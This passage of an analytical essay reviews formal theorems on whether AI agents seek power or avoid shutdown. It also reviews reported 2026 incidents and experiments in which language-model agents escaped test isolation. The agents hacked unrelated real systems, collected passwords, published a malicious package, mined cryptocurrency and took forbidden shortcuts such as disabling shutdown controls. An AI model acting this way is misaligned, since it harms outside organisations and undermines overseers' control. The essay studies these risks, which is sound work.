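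The next question is whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, so under most reward functions, an agent that could reach whichever screen had the highest reward would leave.

A trained agent has to learn how to leave the first room. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to get out of the first room, so no choice of item values can make it leave, and it is not retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If it trains an agent that stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values produces an agent that leaves. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021 that explores much more widely, should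 be even more retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. This is almost the reverse of the argument from intractable goals, in which the difficulty of a goal leads an agent to seek power. DQN stays in the first room because the game is too hard for it, and an agent needs greater ability to get out.

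The same is true of a planner that knows only some of its options. The theorem applies to it if we count only the outcomes it knows how to reach. In the last section's example with two hidden end-states, an agent that has learned only the easy routes knows two end-states on the left and one on the right. For most goals it goes left, even though the right has more end-states in total.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that a procedure will acquire the tendency after some finite time if, as it runs longer, it approaches a procedure that has the tendency. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly improves its estimates of the states' values until it finds an optimal policy. Even if the conjecture is true, this could take longer than any real agent has.

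### Goals that training leaves open

Training rules out many possible goals, so a trained agent's goal is not a random choice from all of them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine the goals that remain. They assume the agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function, though perhaps not the one its designers used. A goal is training-compatible if all the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal for that goal. They also assume training picks a training-compatible goal at random, with equal probability for each.

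One example is an agent trained to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent enters a situation it never met in training and cannot return to any state it saw during training. One action shuts it down. It could also reach n other states and keep returning to them. Training never visited any of these states, so a goal that is compatible with training stays compatible when their rewards are swapped.

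Suppose shutdown is best for some goal. The agent would collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but could collect the reward of any of the n places repeatedly. If shutdown is still best when the agent cares enough about the future, the shutdown state must have a larger reward than any of the places. Swapping its reward with that of any one place lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it now avoids shutdown. There are n such swaps, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With nine places, this is 90 per cent.

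The words "probable and predictive" come from an essay by Rohin Shah. A claim about an agent's goal is probable if training is likely to produce such a goal, and predictive if an observer can use it to predict what the agent will do in new situations. The 2021 theorems counted goals that training might have ruled out. Knowing only which goals are compatible with training would not let an observer predict much, since those goals can favour different actions in any new situation. Krakovna and Kramar show that most of them nevertheless lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

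How many agree depends heavily on how the model treats rewards. Suppose the agent can either shut down or settle in any of three places one step away. The rewards are independent and evenly distributed, and the discount rate is 0.9, so a reward the agent collects forever is worth ten times one it collects once.

| Range of rewards | Shutdown reward | Share of goals for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
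| 0 to 1 | Collected forever | 1 in 4 |
| 0 to 1 | Collected once | 1 in 4,000 |
| −1 to 0 | Collected once | About 86 per cent |

Krakovna and Kramar's model matches the middle row. They exclude the bottom row by assuming that rewards are never negative, but an agent has good reason to shut down if every state it could reach has a negative reward.

The assumption that training picks goals at random is also doubtful. An agent that learned to run to the end of the level applies the same goal to new levels, so its rewards there follow a pattern, which swapping rewards between unfamiliar states would destroy. The addition experiment in the last section is another reason to doubt that training treats all compatible solutions equally.

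The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new situation. Turner and Tadepalli removed the need for optimal choice, and Krakovna and Kramar allowed the agent's goal to differ from the reward used in training. Neither paper covers an agent that has learned an unintended goal and is also bad at pursuing it.

### A theorem about the agent's own limits

Retargetability partly addresses Ngo's complaint that optimal policies are nothing like real agents. But "most" still refers to an observer's count of the goals that would lead to a given choice, so the theorem does not show that any particular agent seeks power because its goal is hard to compute. Thorstad adds that most of the later theorems build on the 2021 model, so many of his objections to that model should apply to them too.

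In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) briefly considers the objection that an AI might be unable to take over the world because the necessary planning problems are computationally too hard. He replies that humans have come close to doing so, and that nobody would dismiss Hitler's chances in 1940 on the grounds that organising supply lines is NP-hard. This is a good answer to the claim that hard problems make power unattainable, but it leaves open whether they give an agent a reason to want power.

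A small example shows what such a theorem would involve. A thief has ten hours to open a combination lock and can test 100 combinations an hour, or 1,000 in total. He could instead spend two hours fetching a machine that tests 500 an hour, and then test 4,000 in the remaining eight hours.

| Possible combinations | Chance without the machine | Chance with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
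| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 100% | 75 |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5 |
| 4 billion | 0.000025% | 0.0001% | 0.000075 |

A thief who could work out the combination would never fetch the machine, so here the difficulty of the problem is the reason for acquiring a resource. He gains most when the machine is just powerful enough to open the lock. For the hardest lock, even a small drawback to fetching the machine would deter him. But if fetching it risked only his chance of opening the lock, his decision would depend on the ratio of his chance with the machine to his chance without it, which is four to one in each of the last three rows.

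A general theorem would have to establish a similar result for a wide range of goals. It would fix the agent's goal, its computing budget and the procedure it actually uses, then prove that acquiring resources produces a net gain in its expected score. The agent would also have to be able to discover this within its budget. The gain would have to shrink or disappear if the same agent had unlimited computation, because otherwise the difficulty of computing the goal would not explain the behaviour.

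No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove such a theorem, though some supply parts of one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines instrumental value by comparing two actions, assuming the agent uses the same rule to choose what it does after either one. That rule need not be optimal, so the definition suits a bounded agent. But the paper notes that results of this kind do not show that arbitrary trained systems will inevitably seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives formal results about convergence but does not model limits on the agent's computation.

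Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every sequence of actions, and that no computer could run. They study Self-AIXI, which avoids the exhaustive search by learning to predict its own actions, and argue that it comes to maximise its empowerment as its policy approaches the optimal one. The agent in their model is uncertain about its environment, and the result concerns the limit of endless experience, so it does not describe an agent with a fixed budget. Their equations also seem to show less than they conclude. The gap between an estimate of the agent's empowerment and the true value shrinks to zero, which makes the estimate accurate but need not move the agent to states where it has more empowerment.

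*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) comes closest. It studies agents with a limited amount of computation, which they can use on the current task or on resources, such as a table of solved chess endgames, that help with later tasks. Suppose a resource takes 100 units of work to build and 1 unit per task to maintain, and saves 5 units on each task. After 25 tasks, it has saved as much work as it took to build and maintain. If its uses become rarer, so that it saves one unit only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it saves just 10 units over 1,000 tasks. Over those tasks, any upkeep above 0.01 units per task would take more work than the resource saves.

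Sunehag gives a similar rule for protecting a resource. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of losing the resource before each task, and restoring it would take 200 units of work, protecting it is worthwhile only if that takes less than 20 units per task. A backup that makes restoration easier therefore weakens the reason to protect the original.

These rules give an agent a reason to acquire resources because of its own computational limits, even if it knows its goal perfectly. But they only compare the effort required by plans that meet the required standard on every task. If the goal is intractable, no plan meets that standard, even with extra resources.

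## Whether usefulness predicts behaviour: Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad

A means can be useful without being worth pursuing. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), gives himself as an example. A billion dollars would help him pursue his goals, but he is unlikely to try for it, because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

He therefore splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable to a superintelligent agent, and the claim that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom treats the second claim as a consequence of the first, but whether pursuit is rational also depends on its downsides, the chance of failure and the agent's other options.

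Some people have suggested to Gallow that these costs would be low for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. This is only partly right, because much of the cost of getting something is the time and material it uses up, and a more capable agent needs less of both, whatever it wants.

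### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. A "world" includes Sia's own actions, so she may want to calculate digits of π and also dislike interrupting the calculation to seize computers. Gallow draws the numbers at random to represent an observer's uncertainty about her desires. The number for each world has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and doesn't help predict the numbers for other worlds. Sia knows her desires and maximises expected utility.

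Gallow proves that, for any two plans, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. No plan is therefore more likely than not to be her favourite, since it would have to beat every rival and it beats each one only half the time. With n plans available, each also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is a quarter for three plans and an eighth for four.

Gallow does find three biases. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many independent numbers. Such averages are rarely extreme, but the best option's expected utility usually is. When the numbers follow a bell curve, the expected utility of an act that could lead to any of 100 worlds with equal probability varies only a tenth as much as that of an act with a certain result. The effect can be small. In Gallow's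 illustration, three acts that differ in how much they leave to chance have 38, 33 and 29 per cent chances of being chosen.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either choose between two prizes, a and b, with her current desires, or first adopt new desires that would make her take a. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two worlds, whereas if she changes them, she gets a single third world. Gallow shows that she keeps them more than half the time, and two times in three if the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the more general idea that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

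Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, she waits on the first day nine times in ten, because the first prize is the best only one time in ten.

Gallow thinks these biases fall well short of Bostrom's list. If Sia improved her own mind, her future would be less predictable, so the bias against chance may count against doing so. A world without humans might offer her fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on her. The biases do not even imply that she will try to survive. Suppose Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, up to three rounds in all. Three of her four possible plans begin by playing, so if she is equally likely to favour any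 of the four, she has a three in four chance of playing at least once.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

The argument about self-improvement seems weaker than the rest. Sia can't predict what she will choose after learning more, but this differs from not knowing how a die will land, because she will use what she has learned to choose something better. An agent at the fork does the same if it can judge the end-states when it reaches the junction.

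A reader of Gallow's online draft objected that most randomly chosen goals would give an agent reason to gain technology and resources early and use the extra control later. Gallow replied that there may be more plans of this kind but their results are harder to predict, and he did not know which of these two biases would be stronger. The reader answered that nearly every agent's best plan could begin with improving its technology even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, so comparing complete plans two at a time would not reveal this. The reader also proposed a setting without either bias, in which technology makes each action ten times as strong but adds no new actions.

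The disagreement depends on whether goals have patterns, as a simplified example shows. A number starts at 0, and an agent has two moves, each of which raises or lowers it by 1. Before moving, the agent can pick up a tool that makes each move change the number by 10 instead. Four plans use the tool and four do not. If the value of every plan is an independent draw, as in Gallow's model, the agent picks up the tool half the time. If the agent wants the number as high or as low as possible, it always picks up the tool. If it wants the number to be exactly 2, it never does. General means are useful because goals have patterns, and Gallow's independence condition removes them. Another reader made nearly the same objection, that similar worlds should usually have similar values.

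Unlike Sia, an agent with an intractable goal has to work out what it wants, and this can change its choices. Suppose the ten prizes have values drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can judge each prize only on its day. It takes the first prize if that is worth more than about 0.85, the most it can expect from carrying on, so it waits on the first day 85 per cent of the time instead of 90. If it can never judge the prizes, it has no reason to wait. An agent that can judge outcomes but can't predict them is a little better off. If each of its plans could lead to any of 10,000 worlds, the plans' expected utilities differ only about a hundredth as much as the utilities of certain outcomes would, so a slight known drawback will usually decide between them.

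### Three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly in response to Gallow and Thorstad. He wanted to keep what is right in the idea without assuming much about the agent's goals or surroundings. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. At any position, each strategy open to the agent gives it a lottery, or probability distribution over the outcomes. The agent has more power when the set of these lotteries is wider.

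Tarsney also draws the agent's values at random, but he does not require them to be independent. He requires that every rearrangement of the values among the outcomes be equally likely, that every pattern of values be possible, and that the agent not be indifferent between all outcomes. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of positions. A ranking is weakly convergent if, for any two positions, such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent is always certain to.

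Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets the agent have either of the first two, and a larger one lets it have any of the three. The agent prefers the larger position when the third outcome is its favourite. Otherwise it is indifferent and, Tarsney assumes, picks at random. It therefore chooses the larger position with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that adding lotteries to a position's set always makes that position more likely to be chosen, so this ranking is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

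Tarsney gets absolute convergence when the new lotteries extend the old set in every direction. For example, an agent might be able to give any outcome it chooses a probability of 50 per cent, with 25 per cent for each of the other two. With more money or computing time, it could raise the 50 to 80 and cut each 25 to 10. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes then wants the extra resources and will take some risk to get them. An agent that cares about only one outcome would accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. Gallow objects that it is trivial to say power is useful if power means being able to pursue one's ends without cost. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will bear costs and risks to get power.

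Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney therefore also compares sets by size, regardless of which outcomes they involve, but this gives weaker results. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so down is the larger set. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, so going up and going down are equally likely. Tarsney proves that strict convergence still holds if the smaller set, after some relabelling of the outcomes, fits inside the larger with room to spare on every side. Some slightly looser conditions would also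 be enough.

### Why no measure of power ranks everything

Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all possible positions can be even weakly convergent while its strict preferences are strictly convergent. In his proof, the agent chooses between the ability to rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely, and the ability to make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, ruling one out leaves three with a probability of 1/3 each, and boosting one gives it 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The last column of the table adds a position with nearly absolute power, in which the agent can give any outcome a probability of 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent.

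| Values of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Boost one | Nearly absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

An agent that is easy to please has only one bad outcome and wants protection against it, while an agent that is hard to please has only one good outcome and wants help getting it. Rearranging an agent's values among the outcomes does not turn one kind of agent into the other. An observer can't say which ability most agents would choose without knowing which kind is more common.

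The last column supports Tarsney's more worrying conclusion. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so if future AI systems have a good chance of getting it, the gaps in the ranking matter much less. The top row shows an exception that Tarsney allows for, an agent whose prospects are already so good that it has no use for the extra control. He adds that the results may be little use for predicting behaviour in a world like the present one, with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power is usually risky.

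One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this would lead an agent to disempower others.

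Tarsney's agent compares two positions by working out the best lottery available from each. An agent whose goal is too hard to compute can't do this. It might rank positions by some general measure of power instead, but Tarsney's proof shows that no such measure is right for most agents in every choice. The agent would need to know at least whether it was easy or hard to please.

How well an agent can rank outcomes also affects how much it should risk for more power. Suppose an agent with the middle row's values ranks the outcomes correctly with probability r and otherwise chooses blindly, which is worth 0.5 on average. Ruling out an outcome is worth 0.5 + r/6, and nearly absolute power is worth 0.5 + 0.48r. If r is 1, the agent would accept up to a 32 per cent risk of getting nothing to move from the weaker position to the stronger. If r is 1/10, it would accept up to about 6 per cent, and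 if r is 0, it would accept no risk.

A hard-to-please agent, like Minsky's theorem-proving machine, has much less to lose. Suppose only one outcome in a million has any value to it, and it can identify that outcome one time in a thousand. Nearly absolute power would still make success hundreds of times as likely as the ability to rule out an outcome would, so the agent would accept a risk of over 99 per cent to get that power. Intractability therefore weakens the reason to seek power when the agent could do fairly well by luck. An agent that would almost never succeed by luck still has a strong reason to seek power, provided that it has some ability to use that power.

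### How much power the arguments support

David Thorstad asks how much power an agent would pursue, and at whose expense. He challenges an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs as follows. It will become possible to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, which want what people want them to want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people. Their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, which will be a catastrophe.

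Thorstad separates three claims that the argument might rely on.

1. Certain means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue those means.
3. They would probably pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument needs the last claim, and Thorstad thinks most of its defenders have argued for weaker ones. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people try to make some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this last fact is because most people find the idea unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

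The usual informal case relies on misalignment, which Thorstad points out comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The last claim requires an agent that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that disempowerment hardly counts. There is evidence of milder failures, though mostly in very simple systems. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests in places with many keys. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when somebody described it, but it is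 much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

Thorstad's objections to Turner's theorems concern what rearranging rewards can establish. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a longer version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) considers two readings of "most". The rearrangements are irrelevant to the agent, because it acts on the rewards it has. They matter to an observer only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged rewards, which depends on its designers and its training. He gives the analogy of a man who meets an old lady and could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Of the 24 ways to rearrange the values he places on these acts, 18 make one of the crimes best, but nobody would conclude from this that he was lucky to have turned out kind.

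Another example, Dreamland, replaces the off switch with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. Once inside, the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents safe by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but thinks it relies on what agents value instead of on the number of states.

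The people Thorstad criticises have replies, though some of them wrote before he did. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that anyone who expects a superintelligence with no concern for humans to leave them alone must show that it would not gain by taking human resources. Thorstad accepts that such an agent would treat people badly, and compares its indifference to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He objects that their model gives no reason to expect so little concern. The modeller chooses how much weight the agent gives to the region where humans live, and if that weight is large, the same theorem implies that the agent will move resources into that region.

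Turner and Tadepalli reply to the charge that rearranging rewards is irrelevant by conjecturing that training with different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, so that most reward settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answers that this conjecture goes well beyond what they proved. Krakovna and Kramar come closer to meeting the objection, because they rearrange only the rewards that training left open. But their result concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without disempowering anybody.

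Tarsney instead replies that when the possible loss is this large, a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He also considers agents that dislike power as such, and says that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think a dislike of power no more likely than a taste for it. He and Thorstad disagree mainly about how much we know about an agent's goals. Tarsney works out what follows if we know nothing, while Thorstad thinks people who train an agent on human writing know more than that. Both could be right, because Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals.

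### The amount worth seeking

A simple model shows how costs, conflict and diminishing returns limit how much it is useful to acquire. Suppose an agent with x units of resources achieves its goal with probability x/(x + K), where K is the amount that would give it an even chance. It has 1 unit and can buy enough to have 3, with a 1 per cent risk that people object and switch it off for good. It can instead take enough to have 9, with a 10 per cent risk of being switched off, or seize all 99 units in the world, with a 50 per cent risk. The table gives its overall chance of success, and the last row is for a goal that resources don't help it achieve.

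| Difficulty of the goal | Keep 1 | Buy up to 3 | Take up to 9 | Seize all 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (K = 0.1) | 91% | 96% | 89% | 50% |
| Moderate (K = 1) | 50% | 74% | 81% | 49.5% |
| Hard (K = 1,000) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Resources make no difference | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.09% | 0.05% |

Each of the four agents would pursue a different amount, and the one in the last row leaves everyone alone. Returns diminish early for the easy goal, so even a small risk of conflict soon outweighs the benefit of having more. For the hard goal, returns have barely begun to diminish at 99 units, and the agent has so little chance of succeeding otherwise that it risks everything.

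An agent with an intractable goal may not know which row it is in. If it thinks its goal is equally likely to be easy or hard, its best plan is to buy up to 3 units, which succeeds 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent for seizing everything. Nearly all of its expected success comes from the easy case, so it acts almost as though the goal were easy. If it is unsure whether it is in the hard row or the last one, it seizes everything. Being unable to compare plans in detail can therefore lead an agent either to buy a few units or to seize everything, depending on which cases it considers plausible.

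Thorstad suggests that designers might discourage harmful trade-offs by making an agent averse to risk or by capping its utility. Neither would restrain the agents in this table. Their utility is already capped, since success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Risk aversion makes no difference when success and failure are the only possible results, because the agent still prefers whichever plan is more likely to succeed.

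A second concern can restrain them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state may seek power without obliterating its rivals, because it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. Suppose each agent in the table minds seizing the world as much as losing 5 percentage points from its chance of success. For the agent with the hard goal, seizing everything adds only 3.7 points compared with taking 9 units, so it would no longer seize everything. But if the risk of seizing everything fell to 1 per cent, the gain would be about 8 points for the hard goal and 17 for the moderate one, and both agents would go ahead. This is another form of Tarsney's point about absolute power.

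As the goal gets harder beyond this point, a weaker concern is enough to stop the agent from seizing resources. At K = 1,000,000, all the resources in the world would give it less than a 0.01 per cent chance of achieving its goal, even with no risk of conflict. It would still seize them if it cared about nothing else, but a dislike of doing so equivalent to 0.01 percentage points of its chance of success would be enough to stop it.

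## Language-model agents given tasks that cannot be done as set

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example of a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a safety test that went wrong. The model had to find a piece of text, called a flag, on a deliberately insecure machine as a hacking exercise, but a bug stopped the machine from starting. The model searched for the machine and discovered that a configuration mistake let it reach the controls for the test machines. It tried to repair the broken machine, failed, and then got the flag by starting a new copy of the machine.

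OpenAI wrote that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal another way. It also called the behaviour "benign", said it was within the range of troubleshooting it expected, and noted that the security of its test system didn't depend on the barrier the model had passed.

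Both descriptions are fair. Access to the controls was useful for much more than one exercise, but the model used it only to get the flag.

The task was obstructed rather than hard to compute. With the machine down, more thinking could not have made the intended route work, and once the model had the controls it could see what to do. The new route may even have been easier than the intended one, since this version of o1-preview could solve only about 43 per cent of high-school-level exercises and 7 per cent of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. A closer test of the argument from intractable goals would be an exercise in which the machine worked but the model couldn't find a way in.

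### Whether the task was blocked

In 2026, agents attempting similar exercises broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September. The instructions stated that its Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, and each run lasted 10 to 34 hours.

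| Model | State of the task when it went outside | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Blocked: it had accidentally made its target unreachable | Took control of an unrelated machine and collected passwords |
| Internal research model | Blocked: the target had shut down after 24 hours | Tried to enter several unrelated systems and got into one |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open, but about 1,800 actions had not produced the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
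| Claude Mythos 5 | Open: it reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |

So an obstruction preceded only two of the four incidents, and in both there is evidence that the model would have stopped if it could. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task and, when the command didn't work, tried seven more times later in the run. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When Anthropic added the same instruction later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

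Opus 4.7 comes closest to an agent with a problem too hard for it, because its target was still running and it had failed to get in. It then widened its search rather than gathering resources. It looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company, found the real company, and searched the user records for the name it needed. It knew the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, a notice that access was forbidden cut its rate of action against the company from about 69 per cent to 23 per cent.

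Mythos 5 did seek resources, though nothing had blocked its task. It had read that someone at the fictional company would install a certain package that nobody had registered yet, so it decided to publish one under that name. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number until it found a free email provider that worked. This was simple instrumental reasoning, in which each resource was a means to the next step. Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it no longer needed it for the task, which an agent accumulating money for general use would have had no reason to do.

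However, some of the model's behaviour does not look like careful reasoning about means. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that it was on real systems in only 1 per cent of its actions. In another test, researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. The rule and its consequences were the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that the model was partly just continuing what it had been doing.

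Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that the model had a goal beyond its exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other cases as serious.

OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes models that got past the controls isolating them from the internet during internal hacking tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to complete those tests when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* adds that the models had reasoned that they could look for answers outside the test environment if they couldn't solve a task inside it. The longer a model reasoned about a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings. This fits the idea that difficulty leads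 agents to look for access, but a longer run also gives an agent more chances to probe.

In a further case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, as described in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to results quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Because the agents already had internet access, the case is mainly about how they used a resource rather than how they acquired one.

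### Mining cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a stranger case, in which a language-model agent called ROME opened a hidden route to an outside computer during training and used some of the project's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake, but the alerts kept returning, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

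Of all these cases, this one looks most like general accumulation, because money and remote access are useful for almost anything. The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of training. Instrumental actions serve some goal, but the account of the incident doesn't identify one. It doesn't connect the mining to a task the agent was failing, or describe any plan for the money.

An agent that was short of computation should use processors to think, but ROME used them to make money by mining cryptocurrency. It might have planned to buy more processors with the proceeds, but a simpler explanation is that it was reproducing something it had learned from text about cloud computing, where unauthorised mining is a common crime. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

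### How often agents take the shortcut

Finding out what causes the behaviour seen in incidents requires an experiment. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) introduces seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is about to run out. The agent can cut usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the approval that company policy requires. Other shortcuts include using someone else's privileged account and disabling the controls that will shut a machine down.

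Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). The versions differed in one respect at a time, so the researchers could see which differences affected how often the models took the shortcut. Each rate in the table comes from 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: policy forbids the shortcut, and the official route works | 1.9% |
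| As above, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Policy is vague about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it does not help | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, and the official route is blocked | 17.6% |

The agents almost never took the shortcut when it was permitted but no longer helped. Blocking the official route had the largest effect on how often they took it, and telling them that success was critical had no effect. The researchers confirmed 83 cases by checking the transcripts, and in 74 of them the agent had tried the official route first.

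In one run, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after cutting usage as far as it safely could. It broke the rules by taking credits from another team, but took only the 500 the task required. In another run, GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. No other model exceeded 6.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. However, an early version of Opus 4.6 was involved in one of the incidents above, so taking no shortcuts in office tasks does not guarantee good behaviour in a long hacking exercise.

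The blocked version also tests how single-minded these agents are. The earlier calculation for a theorem-proving machine implies that an agent that cares only about its goal should accept any risk when it otherwise has no chance of success. But agents took no shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. Some may not have found one, but others, like GPT-5.5, stopped because of a rule. Thorstad would expect this of agents that give weight to more than one thing.

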